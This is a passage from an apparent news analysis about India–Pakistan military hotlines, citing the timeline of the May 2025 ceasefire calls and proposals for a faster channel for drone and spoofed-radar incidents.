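Hotlines cover the most AI-related dangers, but they depend on somebody being willing to talk. On 10 May 2025, according to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 am. They spoke at 1:15 pm and agreed the ceasefire at 3:30. The six hours from first call to ceasefire were quick for ending a war, but that would be far too slow for identifying a missile that lands in seven minutes. India said its officer had been in meetings when Pakistan first called, though Clary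 thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what he should say. Singh also mentions reports that the line was disrupted at critical moments.

Khan's proposals for quick clarification include a separate channel for drone incidents. It would be better suited to incidents involving swarms and spoofed radar tracks than a hotline between two generals. For it to work, the officers on duty would need permission to admit a mistake before their governments had agreed on what to say.
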